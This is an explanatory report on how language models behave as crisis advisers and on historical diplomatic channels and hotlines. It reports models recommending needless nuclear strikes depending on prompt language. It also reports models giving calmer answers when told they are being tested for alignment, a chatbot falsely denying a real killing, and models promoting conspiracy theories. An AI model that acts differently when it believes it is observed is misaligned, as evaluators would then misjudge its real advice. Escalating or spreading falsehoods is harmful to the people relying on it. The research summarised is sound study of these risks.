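In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a designer of American nuclear weapons, suspect that the rules of the games explain escalation more than the models do. They had models play two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. When the models set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its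 own terms, the game turned nuclear.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they cannot say which feature kept the first two versions calm. Their explanation fits Payne's simulated crises, in which the models competed for territory. But it would do little to reassure a government, because officials nearly always have a goal when they ask for advice, and "on our terms" is a common one.

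The facts in a briefing also affect how willing a model says it is to use force. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) described five military interventions to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and varied seven facts in each, such as the chance of victory and the expected number of deaths. The model rated its willingness to invade from 0 to 100, averaging 34.9. Strong domestic support raised the rating by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by 23. Heavy military losses, civilian deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points. Other models gave similar weight to support and victory, although their average ratings ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

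A general staff that overestimated its chances of winning would present that estimate to a language model as fact. The model could not check the estimate against the actual strength of the forces, so it would base its recommendation on the same overestimate.

### One added sentence

Users can also make a model less likely to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* repeats Rivera and colleagues' peaceful-start game with a small model from the French company Mistral. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38 percent, and lowering it almost to zero cut the score by 48 percent. An instruction to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and ended the use of nuclear weapons. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation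 cut the score by only 8 percent.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* concludes that calls to restrict such models are premature. The evidence is one small model and ten runs of each version. The game also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a low score could reflect wise restraint or a habit of giving in. A low temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer more often, but that answer can still be bad. The seven models in the first CSIS set disagreed with each other even at temperature zero.

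*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* shows that a model's advice in a crisis can depend heavily on the language of the question. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians. The researcher asked each question 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows how often, as a percentage of runs, four of the models recommended a nuclear strike although their side was already winning easily.

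| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |

When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet recommended a strike in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese ones. When a strike was the only way to win, it recommended one in 97 percent of English runs and 90 percent of Japanese ones. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a strike in most runs whatever the language. Japanese therefore reduced strike recommendations in only some models, while French and Portuguese increased them in Gemini Pro.

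The language the model reasoned in seemed to matter more than the language of the question. When asked in English but told to reason in Japanese, Claude Sonnet recommended a needless strike in 37 percent of runs. Telling it to reason in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent, although the instruction added no facts about the crisis.

These percentages come from a very artificial setting. The prompt presented the contest as a board game, because several models refuse to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. Real nuclear powers also have to fear retaliation, or at least the reaction of the victim's allies. But the result suggests that ministries in Tokyo and Paris could ask the same model the same question and get different advice.

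A model may also give calmer advice when it appears to be under test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to act as the leader of a country and say how willing they were to start a war. Each question gave high or low values for five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Half of the 12,800 answers were to these questions alone, and half were to the same questions preceded by the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values."

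That sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100. All 20 models became less willing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had been the most influential fact for 17 models, but with the sentence added, civilian victims were the most influential for 12. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. There is only weak evidence that they gave more weight to civilian victims.

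The experiment does not show that the models were deceiving anyone. The added sentence mentions human values as well as a test, so the models may have responded to that reminder of values. Either way, a defence ministry that tests a model before buying it could see more peaceful advice than its officers will get in a crisis.

### Leading questions

The way an official words a question shapes much of the advice a model gives. For example, if a minister believes that a neighbour's troop movements are a bluff, his aide might ask a model, "How can we call their bluff without looking weak?" The question assumes the bluff is real, makes looking strong a goal and leaves out the possibility that the neighbour is frightened. The model might suggest moving two brigades to the border and give good reasons for it. The minister may then count this fluent advice as a second opinion, even though it is based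 on his own assumption.

Each part of this example has some experimental support. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear advice rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. League and Dawson's players turned to nuclear weapons after receiving an explicit goal. In the charity experiment described earlier, a chatbot that was supposed only to advise mostly affirmed what people already planned.

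The order in which options are listed can affect a model's choice. When Llama 4 Maverick had to choose whether to cooperate on arms control, it picked the second option listed 65 percent of the time. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options to cancel this out, but an official typing in a list probably wouldn't think to do so.

CSIS recommends training officials to ask precise, logically structured questions. That would help with vague questions, but a precise question can still assume its own answer. The official could instead ask the same thing from the neighbour's point of view ("Why might they be moving troops, and what would they do if we moved ours?"), repeat it several times and try a second model. If the advice changes, it depended on the wording. Consistent advice may still be wrong, because the models may share a mistake or the official may have given them all the same false fact.

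### Whether officials follow the advice

No known experiment has tested whether ministers, generals or expert wargame players make different decisions in a crisis with a language model's advice than without it. The closest evidence is mostly about soldiers who identify aircraft or approve targets.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, saw aircraft for a few seconds and judged whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadets then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

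In the easier rounds, the cadets could check an aircraft's shape against a guide. They followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Both figures are shares of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent.

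The cadets also appear to have rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds, almost the same rate as the public. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust. It is based on 516 rounds, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which cadets had already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

Rejecting a machine's output can also be fatal. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew overruled it.

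The cadets responded to advice in much the same way whether the researchers attributed it to AI or to a person. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). This is sensible if the description is accurate, but nobody can test a crisis adviser the way they can test an aircraft-recognition system, because there is no agreed list of right answers.

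*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found more distrust in a larger and more experienced group. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a copy of a real targeting system. They were reluctant to trust the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but less reluctant when the system explained its recommendations. A language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any recommendation, so explanations might also make officers trust bad advice.

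People may behave differently in a war than in an experiment. *Black Box Warfare* mentions reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think these early reports were probably wrong.

An experiment with 113 people came closer to simulating a leader's decision in a nuclear crisis, though 68 percent had no relevant expertise. Participants read about five confrontations between the United States and North Korea and decided each time whether to strike first. In the last one, the warning data looked mild, but a supposed AI system put the chance of a North Korean attack at 67 percent and recommended a strike. Of those who had seen the system perform reliably four times, 31.4 percent chose to strike, compared with 8.8 percent of those who had no AI advice and 9.1 percent of those who had seen the system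 fail badly once. No group received the same advice from a person, so participants might have trusted a human analyst just as much.

Other expert work addresses the question only indirectly. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) asked specialists to imagine an AI adviser in the US National Security Council during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The Cato Institute summarises survey experiments in which the use of AI by friendly or rival forces affected American national security practitioners' crisis decisions, but these concern attitudes to AI-enabled forces more than chatbot advice. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, wrote that little research had explored whether AI affects military decision-making. Four years later, Kahn and colleagues still describe the evidence as limited.

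### Will leaders defer to a machine?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the wargames test a situation that will not happen, because leaders would not let a machine decide on a nuclear strike. Politicians have great confidence in their own judgement and would not let a machine choose even a Supreme Court justice. A democratic leader who proposed giving a machine control over nuclear strikes would face public outrage, and dictators are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

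Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for human control over nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control.

This is a strong argument about the order to launch nuclear weapons, and the experiments on soldiers give it some support, since most of them did not obey the machine. It is weaker for the smaller decisions that usually come earlier in a crisis, such as boarding a ship or putting aircraft on alert. Junior officers, who are less self-confident than a president and have little time, prepare many of those decisions.

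A leader can also depend on a model without deferring to it. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen on which an AI system highlights one building while the aircraft are running out of fuel. The commander still decides, but the system has already determined which options the commander considers. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that AI shifts parts of human judgement into the system. A model that cut 40 pages of reports to one page and ten options to three would have a similar influence in a cabinet office.

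Even the sceptical article in AI Frontiers gives a reason to worry about such lists. It says that leaders tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear, and that American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban missile crisis. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes, and the group settled on a naval blockade after several days of argument. In a similar crisis today, a model could produce a polished plan for air strikes within minutes, before anyone had thought of a blockade.

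Short lists also tend to leave out conditional offers. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "None of the above" added. In 14 of 24 answers on arms control, the models chose it and proposed cooperating under certain conditions, which the original two options did not allow. An aide who asks for a yes or a no would never see that proposal.

Using the same model in several departments could make the problem worse. Defense One (2026) cites research from the US Air Force Research Laboratory indicating that wide use of language models can make people reason more alike. If the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and the intelligence service all consult one model, the leader may receive the same advice three times and mistake it for agreement between independent advisers. American reports from the Gulf of Tonkin misled Washington in a similar way in 1964 because they seemed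 to confirm each other.

In the 2026 case of the Chinese ship, no leader asked a machine whether to use force, and people made every decision, so rules that require a human decision would not have prevented the incident. A rule requiring labels on the parts of a report that came from a model might have prompted someone to check the cargo sooner. When officials want advice on what to do, they could write down their own options before consulting a model.

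## Messages that calm a crisis

Leaders who fear a war can also write to each other to prevent one. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and Tsar Nicholas II of Russia exchanged ten telegrams between 29 July and 1 August 1914, but their countries still went to war. By the count in Unredacted's *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010), President John Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also exchanged ten messages in October 1962, and reached a settlement.

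### The Kaiser and the Tsar, 1914

Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, a month after the murder of the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand started the crisis. Russia supported Serbia. The Kaiser and the Tsar were cousins by marriage who wrote to each other in English and signed themselves "Willy" and "Nicky". The Tsar sent his first telegram at 1 a.m. on 29 July, according to the texts reprinted in Lupşor's *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*. He called the war on Serbia ignoble, warned that pressure at home would soon force him into extreme measures, and begged the Kaiser to hold Austria back. The Kaiser's first telegram crossed with it. He promised to use his influence in Vienna but wanted everyone morally responsible for the murder to be punished.

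On 29 July the Tsar signed an order to mobilise the whole Russian army. That evening the Kaiser sent him a telegram suggesting that Russia could stay a spectator and warning that Russian military measures would jeopardise the Kaiser's position as mediator. Within 20 minutes of receiving it, the Tsar cancelled the order and mobilised only against Austria, according to *Cousins on the Brink* (Žukas, 2026). The telegram stopped general mobilisation for only a day.

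The Tsar also asked why Germany's ambassador had delivered a much harsher message than the Kaiser's and proposed sending the Austro-Serbian dispute to the Hague Conference. The Kaiser denied any contradiction and ignored the proposal.

At 1:20 a.m. on 30 July the Tsar tried to reassure his cousin, the Kaiser, by explaining that Russia had decided on its current military measures five days earlier, as a defence against Austria's preparations. The Kaiser concluded that Russia had used his mediation to gain a five-day start, and wrote in the margin that the Tsar had "simply tricked us". That afternoon he replied that the Tsar alone now bore the responsibility for peace or war. Meanwhile Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded the Tsar to order general mobilisation again.

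The next two telegrams crossed on 31 July. The Tsar wrote that it was "technically impossible" to stop the military preparations, but gave his solemn word that his troops would not provoke anyone while talks continued. The Kaiser wrote that Russia could still save the peace by stopping its preparations. Germany then issued an ultimatum giving Russia twelve hours to do so. On 1 August the Tsar asked for the same promise in return, that German mobilisation did not mean war. The Kaiser could hardly give it, because Germany's war plan sent the army straight into Luxembourg and Belgium. He demanded an immediate answer to the ultimatum, and Germany declared war that evening.

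Historians disagree about how sincere the telegrams were. The Kaiser's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, drafted at least the first German one, and Žukas describes historians who see the German side of the exchange as an attempt to put the blame on Russia. Others see a real effort at peace. On 28 July the Kaiser had decided that Serbia's answer to Austria's demands removed the reason for war, and proposed that Austria halt at Belgrade. Bethmann Hollweg did not pass the full message on to Vienna. So even if the Kaiser meant what he promised the Tsar, his chancellor was weakening that promise.

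### Kennedy and Khrushchev, 1962

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. In a letter to Khrushchev that day, he described it as the minimum necessary and warned him not to misjudge it. Khrushchev replied the next day that the blockade was aggression and a serious threat to peace. In a draft of his answer, Kennedy asked that neither of them do anything to make events harder to control, and that Soviet ships not challenge the blockade.

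Khrushchev sent another angry letter on 24 October, but Soviet ships were acting cautiously. Roger Hilsman, the State Department's head of intelligence, reported on 25 October that Soviet ships were still turning away from Cuba and that apparently only tankers remained on course. He also noted that one tanker's crew had told the Americans what it was carrying when they asked. Kennedy's letter that day mostly complained that Soviet assurances about Cuba had been false, though he ended by hoping for a return to the earlier situation.

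The first five messages therefore contained many accusations and no terms for a settlement. The sixth, which Khrushchev sent on 26 October, offered vague terms. He compared the crisis to a knotted rope that would tighten the harder he and Kennedy pulled. He proposed that Soviet ships carry no more weapons to Cuba and that the United States promise not to invade, and said the need for Soviet military specialists there would then disappear. He also insisted that the missiles were defensive, which Kennedy did not believe.

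The next day Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States also remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey. A Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba a few hours later. Kennedy thought he would have to bargain over Turkey. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev personally, argued that Khrushchev might settle for being able to say he had saved Cuba.

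That evening Kennedy replied to the letter of 26 October and made its offer more definite than Khrushchev had. "As I read your letter," he wrote, the Soviet Union would remove the weapons under United Nations observation, and the United States would end the blockade and give assurances against an invasion. Khrushchev had written only that the question of armaments "would look different" if the threat to Cuba ended, and had not offered to remove the missiles. Kennedy addressed the demand about Turkey only with a vague phrase about "other armaments", which they could discuss later.

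President Kennedy dealt with the missiles in Turkey privately. The same night, his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, Robert Kennedy said that the missiles could be removed within four or five months, but that the president could say nothing about it publicly because NATO had formally decided to put them there. He asked for an answer the next day and stressed that this was a request, not an ultimatum.

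On 28 October Khrushchev announced on Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy replied before the official text had reached him. In a private letter, Khrushchev agreed to keep the Turkish arrangement secret and noted that he had taken it into account when accepting Kennedy's terms. Robert Kennedy kept that letter overnight and then asked Dobrynin to take it back, because it described a trade. American officials later told their embassies in Ankara and Rome to avoid comparisons between the two withdrawals, according to the National Security Archive. No treaty recorded the promise not to invade Cuba. A later State Department memo called the understanding "implicit" and noted that both sides had kept it.

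### Why only one exchange helped

The messages of 1914 were warmer than the letters of 1962, travelled faster and needed no translator, so they were not obviously worse. The biggest difference was the danger of waiting. In July 1914 each general staff believed that a few days' delay could lose the war, so every hour spent on diplomacy seemed to help the enemy. This is an example of Fearon's commitment problem. In 1962 the blockade could stay in place while the two leaders wrote, although the missile sites came closer to completion every day.

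Kennedy and Khrushchev also had better control of their armed forces than the Tsar did. The Tsar stopped his army once, but his ministers and generals changed his mind within a day. In 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down the American plane without Moscow's approval, but even so, Kennedy held off the retaliation his military wanted. The two leaders also controlled what they were bargaining over. Khrushchev could withdraw his missiles without the consent of Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, while neither the Kaiser nor the Tsar commanded the Austrian army that was attacking Serbia.

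Keeping the concession private let Kennedy make it without political damage at home or in NATO. It probably made Khrushchev's retreat easier to bear, but it may not have decided the matter. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet records for *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), found that Khrushchev had told his colleagues they should accept Kennedy's terms before Dobrynin's report arrived.

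Finally, each side in 1962 could check the other's words against its actions. Soviet ships turned round, and American aircraft could photograph the missile sites as crews dismantled them. In 1914, the Tsar's promises of restraint reached Berlin together with accurate reports of Russian mobilisation, which contradicted them.

### Translation and restatement

Language models could have saved some time in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 by translating messages faster. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October reached the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., and the embassy dated its translated telegram 7 p.m., so translation took at most two and a quarter hours. The last part of the telegram reached Washington about eleven hours after the letter arrived at the embassy. Sending the text took most of the remaining time, a delay that the hotline of 1963 addressed. A model would translate such a letter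 in seconds, though an official would still want to check it.

Faster messages can also make a crisis worse. Žukas cites research showing that the telegraph flooded foreign ministries with messages in July 1914 and made it harder to think. France's ambassador in St Petersburg wrote on 27 July that the telegrams and calls had made his head spin.

A model could be more useful for doing what Kennedy did on 27 October, when he found an offer in a long, rambling letter and restated it for the other side to confirm. An official could also ask a model to argue the rival government's case. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 American Democrats and Republicans talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. Afterwards, their guesses about the other party's views on environmental policy were more accurate by 0.39 points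 on a five-point scale. They also felt warmer towards its supporters, especially if they had found the chatbot informative.

Researchers can check a model's guesses about American voters against surveys, and models are trained on a great deal of text by those voters. But nobody can survey a rival's inner cabinet. A model that plays a foreign leader may repeat what outsiders have written about him, which could make an official more confident in a mistaken view of him.

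### Correcting false beliefs

The best-tested calming use of chatbots is to argue people out of conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people. Rumours in a crisis often take this form. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. The effects of political persuasion have usually been much shorter-lived. This one may have lasted because the chatbot gave people facts about a particular claim.

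In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why this works by changing one feature at a time in a study of 2,193 Americans. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The first six versions come from the first experiment and the last three from the second.

| Version of the conversation | Average drop in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
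| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told beforehand that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Chatbot told not to use facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation, second experiment | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. A single tailored message kept about 79 percent of the effect, which matters for diplomacy because a government might get only one message across. But people did not abandon their theories in large numbers. After the standard conversation in the first experiment, average belief was still 69.6, and only 16.5 percent of those who had leaned towards believing ended up leaning against.

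A crisis is harder, because few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of two shootings, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking with a chatbot for about seven minutes lowered belief in conspiracy theories by roughly 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of 15 checked facts did. When little was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied more on urging caution and pointing people to reliable sources.

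The researchers questioned participants again one to two months later but asked about new events, so the answers do not show how long the original corrections lasted. People who had discussed the attempt on Trump were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt, but those who had discussed Kirk's death were no less suspicious about a later attack on a church.

In 34 conversations the chatbot wrongly claimed that nobody had murdered Kirk. It would be dangerous for a chatbot to tell frightened people that a real attack had not happened. People could also use chatbots to inflame a dispute. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories. Later corrections reversed the effect, and instructing a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced it.

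Correction can calm a crisis only when the alarming belief is false. A chatbot that told the Kaiser the truth on 31 July 1914 would have confirmed that Russia was mobilising.

### Finding common ground

When both sides have their facts right, they still need terms they can accept. The best-known attempt to find such terms with language models is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafts several possible group statements, for example 32, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The program counts these predictions as votes and shows the group the winner. Members then write criticisms, and the system produces a revised statement. A round takes about 15 minutes, according to Tessler, Evans and colleagues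 (2026) in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system on 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators in 56 percent of cases, according to Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned using AI can help groups find common ground*. That is a modest advantage over the 50 percent expected by chance, though the system took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The simulated election contributed more to the result than the drafting did.

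Critics question what the agreement means. An article in Communications of the ACM notes that the study did not measure whether participants came to understand or respect each other more. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in *Science* that people may trust the machine because they wrongly think it is objective. Two governments in a dispute would ask who had built the machine.

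Models are worse at knowing when to speak. *CC-Mediation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,661 written conflicts between people from different cultures. The models tended to choose when to step in based on how far the conversation had gone, regardless of its content. Other researchers have tried AI mediators on disputes between buyers and sellers and between roommates.

The closest known case to a conflict between states comes from the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024. Each side first held its own discussions. About 120 people then joined a joint round in Hebrew, Arabic and English, with software translating their statements as they wrote. The organisers scored each statement mainly by its support in the group that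 liked it least, so a statement with 95 percent support on one side and 40 percent on the other would score 40. This method suits a dispute between two governments better than counting votes, because neither can outvote the other.

OpenAI's GPT-4 models turned the most widely supported statements into clear sentences in a few hours, work that can take negotiators months. Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked the results, and the participants voted on them with no AI involved. Five demands to world leaders each won at least 90 percent support in every group, with an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages ranked first. Five messages to people in the region each won at least 84 percent support. The human facilitators made one of the most useful advances when they agreed that explaining the causes of the 7 October 2023 attack was different from justifying it, which Israeli participants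 had called unacceptable.

The participants already worked for peace, and Konya and colleagues acknowledge that people agree more easily on bland statements than on concrete ones. The project also had no comparison group. Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire in January 2025, about six months after the project ended, but no evidence links it to the project.

United Nations officials have used similar online discussions since 2020, including during ceasefire negotiations in Libya. Those discussions relied on software that estimated how participants would vote on each other's statements. Konya and colleagues think their project may be the first to study language models in this role during a serious conflict. No known study shows a language model calming a real dispute between states. The experiments involved citizens who had agreed to take part, not military leaders.

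## Hotlines and proof of who sent a message

An offer made in a crisis is useful only if the leader who receives it believes it came from the other government. Ambassadors and sealed letters can provide that assurance, but slowly. Since 1963 some governments have also kept hotlines, standing channels between leaders or armed forces for use in a crisis. A hotline combines speed with authentication, which means confirming who sent a message and that nobody has altered it.

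### The line between Washington and Moscow

Slow telegrams delayed Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962, and the Soviet embassy in Washington also depended on them. Ambassador Dobrynin recalled in his memoirs that he handed coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle and could only hope that the young man would ride straight back to the office.

Earlier in 1962, both governments had included a faster link in their plans for general disarmament, where it depended on agreement about everything else, according to the State Department history reprinted in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. In December 1962 the United States proposed the link as a separate measure. Kennedy said the following June that it would help to avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings" (quoted in Miller, 2024, *Nuclear Hotlines*). The two governments signed an agreement ten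 days after his speech, and the line opened on 30 August 1963.

The hotline between Moscow and Washington connected teleprinters, machines that print typed messages sent by wire, not the red telephones shown in films. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each side gave the other four sets of its own machines. Translators worked at the receiving end, so they always had the original text.

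That proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned President Johnson that if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". Llewellyn Thompson, the former ambassador who had advised Kennedy in 1962, confirmed that the Russian text contained those words, and Johnson ordered the American fleet in the Mediterranean to move closer to Syria.

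Writing also gave leaders time to think. According to VOA, the American state broadcaster, the designers wanted to speed up written exchanges and slow down spoken ones, because a live conversation could produce translation errors or heated misunderstandings. The historian Bernd Greiner told DW, the German broadcaster, that another reason for using telex was that it couldn't be tapped like a telephone. A spy could have tapped the cable, which ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, but would have seen only encrypted text.

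#### How the tapes worked

The scrambling relied on pairs of identical paper tapes punched with random characters, one at each end of the line. A teleprinter sent every letter as five signals, written here as 0s and 1s. The letter T was 00001. If the tape had 01101 at that point, the machine compared the two codes position by position and sent 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed, which gives 01100. The machine in the other capital compared 01100 with its own tape in the same way and got back 00001, or T. Operators used each stretch of tape only once. A spy without the tape could learn nothing about the letter, because every letter was equally likely to produce 01100.

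Each government made the tapes for the messages it would send and gave copies to the other's embassy in its own capital, which sent them home. Only someone with the Soviet tape could send text that made sense in Washington, so proof of identity depended on diplomats carrying tapes. The *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union on modernising the link also required one-time tapes. When the two sides switched to fax machines in the 1980s, they put the random characters on floppy disks.

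One-time tapes hide a message but do not stop someone from altering it. An intruder who controlled the cable and knew where the T falls in "We will not attack" could change the message without having a tape. Reversing the first two signals of the encrypted letter would change, for example, 01100 to 10100. The tape in Washington would decode this as 11001, the code for W, and the printer would type "We will now attack". There is no public record of anyone trying this on the hotline, and repeating the message over the back-up radio circuit would have exposed it. Modern systems attach a check value, computed from the whole message with a secret key, so that any change shows up.

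Operators tested the line every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones. They sent passages of Shakespeare, Mark Twain and Chekhov. The Americans avoided *Winnie the Pooh* in case the Soviets took a story about a bear as a comment on Russia. The tests showed that the machines worked and the tapes matched. The line sometimes failed, as when a Danish bulldozer driver cut the cable and when a Finnish farmer cut it with a plough.

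#### What leaders used it for

The hotline carried threats such as Kosygin's, but it was most useful for explaining movements that the other side could see. On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet ships in the area could watch where the planes went, so the Soviets could check his claim.

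Presidents had used the text line more than 15 times by 1990, according to The Moscow Times (2013), and have preferred telephone calls since then. In 2008 the two governments replaced the old equipment with a computer network that carries emails and has a chat program for the operators. A telephone call is quicker and more personal, but it requires the live translation that the line's designers wanted to avoid in 1963. It also relies partly on the leader's voice to show who is speaking, and a voice was good evidence of that in 1963.

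### Notices, ceasefires and silence

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, and the centres started work in 1988. They exchange the notices that arms control agreements require, such as warnings of missile tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, they are separate from the hotline, which is reserved for heads of government.

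On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new nuclear-capable ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said its centre had sent Washington an automatic notice 30 minutes earlier, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving a brief warning. Russia could have sent a false notice just as easily, but after more than 30 years of accurate notices, a lie would have destroyed the value of all its later ones.

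Since 1971, a military hotline has connected the officers who direct the Indian and Pakistani armies' operations. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, the Indian officer, said that he tried to explain India's missile strikes to his Pakistani counterpart on the morning of 7 May 2025 and received only a warning of a severe response. Three days later, the hotline helped to end the fighting. According to India's foreign ministry, Pakistan's embassy in Delhi asked for a call at 12:37 p.m. on 10 May, after technical problems had kept Pakistan from connecting. The two officers spoke at 3:35 p.m. and agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Each accused the other's side of violations that night, but the ceasefire then held.

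The hotline call was the last step of a longer negotiation. *Four Days in May* (2025), from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, concludes that the United States played a major role in the final hours, though India says it settled the matter directly with Pakistan. The report also finds that each side was sometimes surprised by the other's choices and probably saw some responses as escalation when the other side meant them as proportionate. The open hotline did not prevent those misreadings, but it let two officers who could order their own forces to stop agree on the exact time when both would do so.

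China and the United States agreed in November 2007 to set up a telephone link between their defence ministries. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, a White House adviser on Asia, complained that such a line had rung for hours in an empty room. China cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

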